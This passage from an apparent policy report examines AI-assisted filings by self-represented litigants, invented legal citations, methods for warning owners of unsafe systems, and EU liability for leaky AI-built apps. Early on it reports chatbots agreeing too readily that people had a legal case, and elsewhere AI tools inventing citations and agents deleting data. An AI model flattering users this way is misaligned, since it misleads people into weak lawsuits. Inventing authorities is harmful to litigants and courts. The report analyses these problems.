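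The same result could also mean that AI led people to file weaker claims, sometimes because a chatbot had agreed too readily that they had a case. Cohen-Sasson's data can't separate these explanations. It is also too early to compare wins, because only 47 of the flagged cases had ended in a clear judgment for either side, and plaintiffs had won about three of those.

Shah and Levy are more positive about the quality of the new cases. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter before AI to more than 900 by mid-2025, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Before AI, judges dismissed about three of these cases for each one that settled. Among the extra cases, they dismissed about 2.5 for each settlement, so the new claims don't look weaker overall.

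These findings are compatible. The flagged complaints made up about a sixth of the finished cases that Cohen-Sasson compared, so a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher among them would raise the overall rate by only about one point, too little to notice in Shah and Levy's totals.

The roughly 500 extra settlements a quarter are a benefit that a count of AI errors would leave out. We don't know how much money they involved, and some defendants may have paid only to end the case. But for most of these plaintiffs, the realistic alternative was not suing. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard can matter to people even if they lose.

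The benefits may not go mainly to the poorest. Courts waive the filing fee for people who can't afford it, and Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But the number of self-represented plaintiffs rose by more than half, so the number with a waiver still grew by about 30%.

### Invented citations

AI tools sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of rulings that deal with these fake citations. The list had 2,334 entries by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

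People without lawyers account for most of the American entries. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) counts 308 of 524 entries in 2025 (59%) and 405 of 668 in 2026 up to late July (61%). Lawyers account for nearly all the rest, even though they are trained to check citations and can lose their licence if they don't. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, blames the tools more than the litigants and calls it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed by them."

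These are only the detected errors, and the true rate is unknown. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists only rulings in which a court discussed the problem and found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. A judge who dismisses a case for another reason may never look up the citations. The 308 entries in 2025 equal less than 1% of that year's 41,490 self-represented federal cases, even if all of them were federal. If judges noticed and wrote about one such case in ten, the true share would be about 7%. To measure it, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings.

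The list can also mislead about trends. In June 2026, *Who Checks the Citations?* described invented citations in court filings as growing steadily. Robert has since reported that the number of entries fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline to better AI models and considers invented citations a fairly small problem. That explanation seems plausible, though judges may also have become less likely to write about invented citations now that they are familiar.

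Models that cite real cases can still give poor legal help. Zhang and colleagues report that the best model in an October 2026 test fully completed only about a quarter of the complex legal tasks. Someone without a lawyer will have trouble recognizing poor help, because a weak argument with real citations looks just like a strong one.

### The "robot lawyer"

The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer, for overstating the quality of its legal help. The Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer and had not employed any lawyers to check its output. In February 2025, the Commission finalized an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and write to people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from claiming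 that its service performs like a human lawyer unless it has evidence.

This makes the company responsible for checking its product, which it can test once for all its subscribers. A tenant with an eviction notice has no practical way to run such a test. But the order governs what DoNotPay advertises, so the company could sell the same chatbot with more modest claims. The order also does little about general chatbots, whose makers don't market them as lawyers and usually tell users to consult a lawyer.

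### A fixed number of reading hours

Congestion can build up in a court even if every filing is honest and every citation is real:

1. Before AI, it took an untrained person many hours to write a complaint, so people mostly sued over things they cared about a great deal. The effort limited the number of filings, but it also kept out people with good claims who wrote badly or had no free time.
2. AI removes most of the effort, and people file more cases and more documents in each case.
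3. Reading takes as long as before, and checking can take longer. A clerk finds a real case within minutes but may keep searching for one that doesn't exist.
4. Courts can't easily add readers, because only Congress can create new federal judgeships. Time spent on a new case therefore comes out of the time for the others.

Suppose a judge has 300 hours a year for reading cases from people without lawyers. Before AI, 100 people file, each case takes three hours to read, and 20 of the claims are valid. With AI, 180 people file and each case takes four hours, which roughly matches the growth Shah and Levy found. The 80 additional claims are weaker on average, and only eight are valid. The judge would now need 720 hours to read every case.

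| | Before AI | With AI, read in order of arrival | With AI, after a quick screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases filed | 100 | 180 | 180 |
| Hours spent on screening | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Cases the judge reads in full | 100 | 75 | 52 |
| Valid claims filed | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Valid claims the judge reads in full | 20 | about 12 | 21 |

More people bring valid claims, but if the judge reads cases in order of arrival, fewer of them get a hearing that year. The eight newcomers with valid claims gain a chance at a hearing, and some of the original 20 lose theirs.

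In the last column, a clerk spends half an hour on each case and picks out the most promising. The clerk misses a quarter of the valid claims, but the judge still reads one more valid claim than before AI. This seems a much better result, though not for the seven people whose valid claims the clerk rejected. They are likely to be the people who explained their cases worst. AI could either help them explain or make their facts harder to find by adding citations.

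Opposing parties also have to read every filing, and they pay their lawyers by the hour. Screening the filings protects them only if it happens before they have to respond.

Federal courts are already handling more documents. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record each filing, order and hearing in a case. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, compared with 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers, so lawyers are adding to the load too. An entry can be one page or a hundred, so the amount of reading may have grown by more or less than the number of entries.

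The delays predicted in the example had not appeared by then. Self-represented cases ended about as quickly as they did before the pandemic. Judges and clerks may have had some spare capacity, worked longer hours or read less carefully, and only less careful reading would harm litigants directly. Filings were also still rising. Cohen-Sasson found that self-represented plaintiffs brought 22.3% of federal civil cases between July and September 2025.

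### Disclosure rules and fines

Most federal district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI in a filing, according to Shah and Levy. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule but decided against it, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). Disclosure takes little effort and keeps almost nobody from filing, but a judge can't tell from it whether the document is any good. It also becomes less useful for deciding which filings to check as more people use AI.

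Disclosing AI use doesn't necessarily protect the litigant either. Charlotin lists an Israeli man who was seeking permission to speak at a conference on the dangers of AI. He told the court that he had used AI and asked that any mistakes be treated as made in good faith. The court refused and fined him 500 shekels for citing judgments that did not exist.

A rule about the citations themselves is more useful. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. People can often confirm that a case exists with a free online search, but checking that they have cited it accurately is harder because it means reading and understanding the judgment.

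Fines are meant to make people check AI output, but courts seldom impose them. By Langham's count, 97 of the 524 American entries in 2025 involved a fine or other payment (19%), compared with 58 of the 668 in the first seven months of 2026 (9%). The falling share suggests that judges have become more lenient or are seeing milder cases, although Langham describes this as a continuing crackdown. TechRound's *AI gave everyone a lawyer now the courts are drowning* found that courts had fined at least 24 self-represented people since mid-2023, compared with the 885 on Charlotin's list by October 2026.

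This leniency is probably sensible. A lawyer who hears about a colleague's fine has a reason to be careful, but Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of the AI-flagged complaints came from people with no earlier case in the sample, few of whom would know about the fines. A large fine could also deter people who have valid claims but can't tell whether their own documents contain a mistake.

Judges can also dismiss a case as punishment, which may end a valid claim because of a bad citation. A federal judge in Mississippi dismissed a woman's federal claims against one officer, partly as a sanction for relying on invented cases, but let her claims under state law continue, in part because a child's interests were involved.

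### Limits on filing

Courts can restrict people who file repeatedly. Charlotin's list includes Craig Wright, whose AI-written documents an English court called "highly verbose and repetitious." The court barred him for three years from starting new claims without a judge's permission. Such an order still allows a valid claim to go ahead, and it affects only someone whose record a judge has examined. But these orders can do little about the overall rise, because most of the AI-flagged complaints came from apparent newcomers.

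Higher filing fees would apply to everyone, but they would filter claims by the amount of money at stake rather than by merit. Adding the $405 federal filing fee to the $200 of drafting effort in the earlier example raises the smallest claim worth filing from $1,000 to about $3,000. The fee would discourage someone with a strong case over $1,500 in unpaid wages and hardly affect someone with a hopeless case over $100,000. Fee waivers help the poorest, but they also remove the limit for anyone who qualifies.

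The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before formal review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. These generated almost 9,000 support tickets. From 1 October, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month, which Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the time volunteer moderators have, and notes that rejected papers count towards it. The cap is also easy to avoid because it applies only to the author who submits the paper, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large teams to take turns. Submissions rose again in October, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might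 have risen further without the cap, but it could not stop growth that came from many people submitting one or two papers each. Courts would have the same difficulty if they capped filings, and a month's delay would be riskier for a tenant facing eviction than for a scientist.

### Tools that courts could provide

Courts could check citations when a document arrives. *Who Checks the Citations?* describes this checking as largely manual today and offers a set of test cases for comparing automatic checkers. A court could send the filer a list of citations its checker can't find and allow a week to correct them. Filers could then fix a mistake before losing a valid claim over it, and the judge would not have to search for cases that don't exist. The checker would have to recognise obscure but real decisions, or it would create extra work for filers who had cited correctly.

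The federal courts already publish complaint forms that lead people through what a judge needs to know. Cohen-Sasson found fewer signs of AI writing in complaints on standard forms, and the form complaints that were flagged as AI did not have the extra citations. This is encouraging because a form that asks who did what, and when, draws out the facts judges look for and is quicker to read. A chatbot could help someone fill it in by asking follow-up questions. But nobody has shown that forms improve results for people who use AI, and a complicated claim may not fit on a form.

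AI can also help the people who review court filings. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, which a plaintiff can win when the defendant never responds. In 4% of them, the court should have refused the judgment because of serious defects in the papers, and in another 10% it should have awarded less. An AI assistant that pointed reviewers to the relevant passages cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34% on tasks that required a long search through documents.

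If the judge in the example saved 34% of the time spent on every case, 300 hours would cover work that used to take about 455. That is still well short of 720 hours, so the court would also need screening or simpler forms. But the assistant doesn't exclude anyone, and in Los Angeles it could have protected debtors who never filed anything.

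## Warning owners and suspending unsafe systems

Courts can check the AI-assisted documents they receive, but booking apps and internet cameras aren't submitted to anyone for checking, so someone has to look for the faulty ones. An outsider can scan the internet for a known fault, warn the owner and, if nothing changes, cut the system off. The owner doesn't need any expertise, but the outsider needs a way to reach the owner, and the owner needs a reason to act.

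### Cameras that attacked other people

The owners of the devices in the Mirai botnet had almost no reason to act. The botnet spread in 2016 through cameras and routers that still had their factory passwords. It infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) puts its later peak at 600,000.

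The botnet's operators used these devices to flood other people's servers with traffic. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* names three of the victims: the hosting company OVH, the internet address service Dyn, and the security news site Krebs on Security. OVH reported attacks of more than one terabit per second, the largest on public record at the time. If 200,000 devices shared that load equally, each would have sent about 5 megabits per second. That is roughly one high-definition video stream, so a family whose camera took part would hardly have noticed.

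No one administered the cameras, but internet providers administered their connections. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) traced almost 88% of infected addresses to consumer broadband networks. A broadband provider can identify the customer using an address, contact them and restrict the connection. An outsider who scans the internet for unsafe devices can usually do none of these things.

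### Warnings from strangers

Most trials have nevertheless tested warnings from strangers. In 2014, a flaw called Heartbleed let attackers read secrets from the memory of many web servers. Researchers emailed half of the contacts for still-vulnerable servers, and the other half nine days later. After eight days, 39.5% of the first half had begun to fix their servers, compared with 26.8% of those not yet warned. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, cite these figures as an encouraging exception to mostly disappointing results.

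In two later trials, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues reported flaws in more than 44,000 websites (*Hey, You Have a Problem*, 2016) and more than 24,000 websites (*Didn't You Hear Me?*, 2018). Both trials kept a comparison group that got no warning while the trial ran.

| Trial | Fault | Fixed after a warning | Fixed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | Outdated WordPress software | 26% | 23% |
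| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | Flaws specific to one site | 13% | 2% |
| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | Outdated WordPress software | 17% | 14% |
| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | Private code folders open to anyone | 24% | 13% |

WordPress is a program for running websites, and many copies update themselves. Sites that were still out of date may have had nobody looking after them, which would explain why warnings helped so little. Flaws specific to one site had no automatic update, and the owners apparently didn't know about them. Few owners fixed these flaws without a warning, so warnings made a larger difference, although the 2% is only four sites out of 185.

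The groomer's open customer table is similar to the site-specific flaws, because no update will close it and nobody else is likely to mention it. But those flaws were on popular websites, which presumably had someone who could understand the report.

Most warnings failed before the site owner read the report. In the 2016 trial, researchers could confirm that only 5.8% of their 35,832 reports had arrived, though about 40% of the reports that owners read led to a fix. In the 2018 trial, researchers put a small image in some emails to detect when somebody opened them. For sites with open code folders, they detected an opened email for 10% of those whose mail went to Google and 37% or more of the others, probably because Google's spam filter caught many of the messages. Only about a quarter of the people who opened the email viewed the full report, and for WordPress sites it was 15%.

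Once owners have viewed a report, skill seems to affect whether they fix the problem. At least 72% of those who viewed a report about an open code folder fixed it, compared with about 36% of the WordPress owners. Stock and colleagues suggest that people who use these code folders tend to be more technical, whereas almost anyone can install WordPress. The groomer is more like the WordPress owners. The researchers wrote to 360 owners who had seen a report and done nothing. Fifteen replied, and six of them thought a fix was unnecessary.

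Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, got the best results by writing directly to network contacts and including the details in the message. Most recipients still took no action, and repeat messages did not help. In the 2018 trial, a first reminder seemed to produce some extra fixes and a second did not. Phone calls, letters and social media looked no more promising than email.

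### Cutting off the connection

The Mirai trial tested a stronger measure at a European internet provider with several million customers. The provider already put customers with infected computers into a "walled garden", a form of quarantine, and now did the same for Mirai:

1. The provider received a daily list of infected addresses from Shadowserver, a nonprofit that collects data on hijacked machines, and looked up the customers.
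2. It limited each customer's connection to 41 websites, including antivirus tools, webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people.
3. A customer who tried to visit any other site saw a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. The same text arrived by email.
4. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done. After two quarantines within 30 days, they had to ask the staff. Anyone still in quarantine after 30 days got the connection back automatically.

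Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, an email alone or no warning for 14 days. *Tell Me You Fixed It* describes a larger comparison at an internet provider, involving 1,688 customers whose devices strangers could use to amplify attacks on others. The provider sent warnings only once a week and emailed people when the quarantine was full, so chance largely decided how each customer was treated, even though this was not a planned experiment.

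| | Quarantine | Email only | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai infections gone within 14 days | 92% of 40 customers | 77% of 40 | 74% of 43 |
| Median time until the Mirai infection disappeared | 26 hours | 74 hours | 66 hours |
| Customers whose exposed devices were no longer visible to scans | 87% of 247 | 75% of 169 | 53% of 1,000 |

Email alone had no measurable effect on Mirai infections but had a clear effect on the exposed devices. The Mirai trial was so small that it could have missed a moderate effect, and even its result for quarantine depends on about seven households. Many Mirai infections also disappeared before anyone could have read an email, because restarting a device removes Mirai. In the group that received no warning, 37% of infections were gone within an hour.

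A restart does not change the password, though, so these devices should have caught Mirai again. In the researchers' laboratory, most of the vulnerable devices caught it again within an hour of restarting. Yet only 5 of the 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial showed another infection in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues could not explain why so few did.

The provider's emails probably worked better than the researchers' because customers knew the sender and had supplied their own addresses. A platform such as Lovable would have the same advantage. A warning could also have more effect than it did on Mirai, because owners could remove Mirai by accident when they restarted a device, whereas a restart wouldn't close the groomer's open table, so fewer owners would fix the problem by chance.

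### Why quarantine worked

In interviews after the Mirai trial, 58 of 60 quarantined customers remembered the warning, compared with 8 of 16 who had received only an email.

Quarantined customers did not need to understand the infection to deal with it. About a third told the provider that they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. Around 40% mentioned disconnecting a device, which works whatever the owner believes about the cause. Customers' confidence in their own security skills was unrelated to whether they succeeded.

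The quarantine also worked without being strict. Among customers with exposed devices who were quarantined once, two-thirds used the form to release themselves. Of these, 86% had fixed the problem, compared with 90% of those who got help from staff. People could have lied on the form and carried on as before, but few did, so an interruption that owners can end themselves may be enough for most.

Quarantine still caused trouble for customers. In the Mirai study, 22 of the 137 quarantined customers said they could not work, and some ran small businesses on a household connection and lost income. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who got only an email. Of the 496 customers with exposed devices who received a warning of either kind, 18% refused to act or denied having a problem. One wanted to keep watching a home security camera while away,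 and another had paid a technician to set up the modem for online games.

The provider never quarantined its business customers or sent them these warnings. Their Mirai infections lasted a median of 198 hours, three times as long as those in the household group that received no warning, perhaps because firms leave their equipment switched on. This is the closest evidence the trials offer on small organisations, and it suggests that a scheme that exempts businesses would miss the longest-lasting infections.

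### Schemes that scan and warn

Shadowserver sends its reports to network operators, who decide what to do with them. Its coverage can be incomplete. At the provider in the Mirai trial, it detected only about a tenth of the infected addresses that another monitoring system recorded each day, and customers at the remaining addresses got no warning.

*Large scale vulnerability notifications research*, from the German research centre CISPA, describes a tool that looks for published flaws in WordPress add-ons and similar software, without trying to exploit them, and sends website owners instructions for fixing them. This approach suits flaws that are already known and have an update, but a badly written access rule in the groomer's app is not publicly listed and has no update.

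Government computer emergency teams can also pass on warnings, and a small business might trust them more than a university. But the 2018 trial avoided them because earlier work found that many did not forward the information. It may be better to warn whoever runs the system. *Make notifications great again* (2017) compared warning the operators of faulty name servers, which translate web addresses, with warning the operators' customers. The operators had slightly higher repair rates, even though the customers should have had more reason to care.

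None of these trials included AI-built apps, so applying them to the groomer requires some guesswork.

### What Lovable could do

In November 2026, Lovable's head of security said the company was considering notifying owners, setting a deadline and suspending apps with serious faults. We know of no app that Lovable has suspended under this proposal.

The proposal is consistent with Lovable's position on the flaw Palmer reported. Owners would remain responsible for their apps' data, but they would at least learn that something was wrong.

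A platform is even better placed than an internet provider to help owners fix the problem. The provider could not tell customers which of their devices were infected, but Lovable could name the table and offer a repair in the editor. If the groomer agreed, the AI could rewrite the access rule, and a separate check could confirm that the new rule works.

A deadline makes sense for a fault that is hard to exploit but is riskier for one that strangers can already use. Stock and colleagues mention a 2014 flaw in the website software Drupal that let attackers plant back doors in thousands of systems within seven hours of its announcement. If Lovable gave the groomer two weeks, the customer list would stay open for that time.

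Lovable could instead close the table immediately and leave the rest of the app running, much as the walled garden still let people use online banking. The booking page could show the shop's phone number until the groomer fixes the table. Having to call would be a nuisance for customers, but the shop would stay open and the list would be private. Lovable could then reserve full suspension for owners who keep reopening the table or never reply.

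### Objections and replies

Scanning other people's systems may be unlawful, and some owners object even when the scan is harmless. On the second day of the 2016 trial, a hosting company threatened to sue the researchers' university. Outsiders can reduce the risk by checking only public files and letting owners opt out. This is difficult with a customer table, because the clearest way to prove that strangers can read the records is to read some. A platform can inspect the access rules without opening any records, and it can ask for permission in its terms of service. *Tell Me You Fixed It* similarly notes that a network operator needs a contractual right to quarantine its customers.

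A real warning can also look like a fraudulent one. A criminal could just as well write "Your app will be suspended unless you click here". *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2021) lists mistrust among the main difficulties of earlier campaigns, and one person phoned by the Mirai researchers thought the interview was a Microsoft scam. Digital signatures did not help in the 2018 trial, where signed emails about open code folders led to slightly fewer repairs than unsigned ones. There is no reliably trusted sender either. *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, on a trial with 581 compromised German websites, describes earlier results on senders as often inconsistent. A platform can avoid most of this by showing the warning inside the editor. Any email could ask the owner to log in as usual, without including a link.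 The warning won't reach an owner who has stopped logging in, but closing the table will still protect the customers.

False alarms are a bigger problem because serious faults are fairly rare. Suppose a platform scans a million apps, of which 2% expose private data. If the scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, it will flag 18,000 faulty apps and 9,800 safe ones. If the platform suspended every flagged app, more than a third of the suspensions would hit owners of safe apps. A second check that cleared nine out of ten false alarms would reduce that share to about 5% of suspensions, if it kept all 18,000 faulty apps flagged.

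The remaining mistakes would do less harm if the platform closed only the table and let the owner reopen it with one click. Someone whose "customer list" is really a public directory of plumbers could restore access within a minute. Some owners would also reopen a list that should be private, but the walled garden carried the same risk, and most people there fixed the fault.

Scanners also can't detect an automation that runs on a private machine. This matters less for leaks, because strangers usually can't reach a system that scanners can't reach, but it matters a great deal for other faults. The bakery's agent, for example, could send wrong invoices for a year without exposing anything to the internet. The company that supplies the AI might be able to spot the pattern, but only by examining its customers' private business, which many owners would reasonably object to.

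The hardest objection to answer is that the company able to act may not want to. An internet provider pays for the quarantine system and its staff, and takes the complaints, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere who would otherwise be attacked. In the study of exposed devices, nine customers threatened to cancel their contracts. Lovable would face the same kinds of expenses and complaints. Cornelißen reports 7,403 sites with exposed email addresses. If half of them needed closing and half of those sites' owners asked for help, the company would have about 1,850 conversations with annoyed customers.

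Email is cheaper than quarantine and provokes fewer complaints, so a company might choose to send only an email. In the study of exposed devices, email achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that quarantine did (22 percentage points over no warning, compared with 33). But a quarter of the customers who got only an email still had an exposed device. If the same share of owners ignored an email about an open customer list, their customers would remain exposed until someone else blocked access to it.

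## Who is liable when a small automation causes harm

A platform would have more reason to secure an exposed customer list if it had to pay for the leak. But under EU law the groomer is held responsible first, and the customers may struggle to claim compensation from the companies behind the booking system.

Suppose the shop is in Germany and a stranger copies the details of all 900 customers. Besides the groomer, three companies were involved: the app platform (Lovable), the database host (Supabase) and the developer of the AI model that wrote the code.

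### Data-protection law and the groomer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The groomer chose to keep customers' addresses to run the shop, and so is the controller, even without knowing that a database exists. Lovable and Supabase probably count as processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. The model's developer has no such role unless customers' data passes through the model, as it would if the AI wrote each reminder.

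A controller has to protect personal data with security that suits the risk. EDPB's *Personal data breaches*, a page from the board of European data-protection regulators, explains that organisations must report some breaches to their regulator within 72 hours and tell the affected people about some of them. Cornelißen notes that an openly readable Lovable database may be a reportable breach, and that the 72 hours start when the owner learns of it, so a groomer who never notices the leak never has to report it. The EDPB's definition also includes accidental loss and destruction, so an agent that deletes the customer list can cause a breach even if no outsider sees the data.

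Customers can claim compensation for distress as well as for lost money. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, that a breach alone does not prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must show it was adequate. The groomer's only evidence would be one test booking. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2024, in a case about data that strangers had collected from Facebook, that losing control of personal data can itself count as damage. It suggested that about €100 could be appropriate. If all 900 customers received that much, the groomer would owe €90,000.

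The customers could also claim from Lovable or Supabase, but only if the company had broken one of the GDPR's rules for processors or ignored the groomer's instructions. A court might treat an AI-written access rule that opened the table as a security failure by Lovable. Lovable would reply that its documentation makes owners responsible for their apps' security.

A recent ruling helps the customers somewhat. The law firm Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the Court of Justice held that platform operators can be responsible under data-protection law without knowing what their users post. But that case concerned an online marketplace, which publishes advertisements as part of its own business. Lovable stores the groomer's customer list for the groomer's purposes, so a court could easily treat Lovable differently.

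The platform's position is weaker when its own product exposes the data. Sifted's *Lovable denies data breach* reports that other people could once see the chat messages in public Lovable projects. The company later said its first response "didn't properly address [the] mistake." If the groomer had pasted the customer list into such a chat, Lovable could hardly blame the access rules in the groomer's app.

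### Private use and its limits

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so someone who builds a swimming log for private use has no duties under it. This exemption does not cover a sports club's membership app, because running a club is not a household activity.

The exemption also does not protect people who publish other people's data publicly. In 2003, the Court of Justice refused to apply the household exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had described her colleagues on a public web page. A Hugging Face dataset of GDPR fines lists a €1,500 fine in 2021 against a private individual in Spain for publishing someone's personal data on a website. A family that puts relatives' birthdays in an app that anyone can open might therefore have legal duties, even if it makes no money from the app.

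The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The exemption does not apply to the groomer, who uses AI for work. However, the Act has little to do with this leak, because the finished booking system is ordinary software written by AI, and the Act's strictest rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) lists new transparency duties under the Act. These could matter if the shop added a chatbot, since customers would have to know they were talking to an AI.

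### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is closer to the problem because it sets security rules for software and connected devices. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. They must also send a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

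The main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027. They include security requirements for design and maintenance, according to the European Commission's description quoted in *Cyber Resilience Act* (Tsai, 2026). A developer whom Tsai also quotes complains of having to provide free security updates for at least five years, which is a long commitment for a groomer who may stop using the app next spring.

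But the Act probably does not cover the groomer's booking page. It applies to products that a manufacturer supplies and the remote services those products need to work, and it generally excludes standalone websites. If the groomer offered customers a phone app to download, the Act could cover both the app and the database behind it, even though the customer list would be equally exposed either way.

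### Product liability without privacy

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software as a product and applies to products that businesses put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The law firm Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after that date could bring an earlier product under the new rules. A groomer who adds a loyalty scheme in January might therefore bring a system built in November 2026 under the directive.

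The directive covers only certain kinds of loss.

| What happens | Does the loss count? |
|---|---|
| A stranger copies the groomer's customer list | No, because a leak does not count by itself |
| A stalker finds a customer through the list, and she develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes, as personal injury |
| An agent permanently deletes a family's photos | Yes, because the family uses them privately |
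| An agent deletes the groomer's bookings | No, because the shop uses them professionally |
| The bakery's agent overcharges a café | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A landlord's heating automation fails and a burst pipe ruins a tenant's furniture | Yes, as property damage |

The European Union deliberately excluded leaks from the directive. In the directive's opening explanations, it distinguishes the destruction of data from leaks and leaves compensation for leaks to data-protection law. It also explains that people who can recover deleted data at no cost do not automatically have a financial loss. The Davidov family, who got their photos back through iCloud, might therefore have had little to claim even if the directive had applied to them.

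In the stalking case, the customer would still have to prove that the leak led to her illness. But the manufacturer could not reduce her compensation by pointing out that the stalker was also to blame.

### Who made the booking system?

The groomer fits the directive's definition of a manufacturer in several ways, since it includes anyone who develops a product, has one designed, puts their own name on one, or makes one for their own use. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. But using a product for the first time in the course of business counts as putting it into service, and the groomer did that on Monday morning. A household that built the same calendar for itself would avoid liability because it wouldn't be using the calendar for business.

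Lovable could be a manufacturer too. Its AI system is a product in its own right, and a court might find that Lovable also developed the booking system, since the groomer only described it. Alternatively, the code and hosting could count as components of the groomer's product, as could Supabase's database and the AI model. The maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the whole product defective and the product's manufacturer had agreed to include it.

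A component maker has a defence if the fault came from the design of the whole product or from the manufacturer's instructions. Lovable might argue that it built what the groomer asked for. The audit by Deng and colleagues weakens that argument, because most of the faults they found involved protections that the request never mentioned, so the design without them presumably came from the AI.

Liability may also depend on the form in which AI delivers its work. The directive covers software however people use it, including over the internet, but the EU's explanations exclude "the mere source code of software." A company whose AI gives the groomer a script to run on a laptop could argue that it supplied only source code. That would be harder to argue for a platform that runs the finished app. The platform can also still change the app, and manufacturers who keep that ability remain responsible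 for missing security updates.

No court has yet applied these definitions to an AI-built app under the new rules. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that judges will have to work out when software errors justify compensation.

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier by letting courts order the defendant to disclose evidence, and by presuming that the product was defective if the defendant does not. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right. These rules help an injured person who cannot read the code, but the groomer cannot read it either, and the groomer's best evidence may be a chat history that Lovable stores.

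### How far each country has got

EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm update, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

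Germany has since joined the first group. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and Nicolas reports that parliament passed the law that month. It is the first comprehensive reform of German product liability law since 1989. Other countries may also have finished since the summer. In countries that miss the deadline, people generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, so they will have to rely on older national law.

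Countries are supposed to adopt nearly identical rules, but some differences remain. Reed Smith notes that Finland will keep holding manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, while Germany mostly does not. This difference might matter if an AI model had a new kind of flaw, but it would hardly matter for a missing access rule, a problem security researchers have understood for years.

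### Laws that leave out small firms

The groomer would have fewer duties in some other places. California's main privacy law, for example, covers a business only if it has annual revenue above $25 million (about $26.6 million after an inflation adjustment in 2025), buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A dog groomer with 900 customers is far below all three thresholds.

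Australia's Privacy Act still exempted most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less after Parliament amended it in 2024, although the government had agreed in principle in 2023 to end the exemption. The exemption does not cover health services or businesses that trade in personal information. The 2024 amendments created a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, but only if someone acted intentionally or recklessly, so customers could not use it against a groomer who had merely been careless.

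The main argument for such exemptions is that many compliance costs barely depend on a firm's size. If the paperwork costs €2,000 a year, the groomer spends more than €2 per customer, while a company with 900,000 customers spends about a fifth of a cent on each. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) cited lower administrative costs as a reason to give slightly larger firms some of the relief that small firms already have.

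A firm's revenue used to be a fair indication of how much data it held, because large databases required staff, but AI weakens that connection. The Lovable forum that exposed more than 80,000 profiles could have been one person's project. Even with twice as many profiles, California's law might not cover it if it earned little and only stored the data, because the law's 100,000 threshold counts people whose information a business buys, sells or shares.

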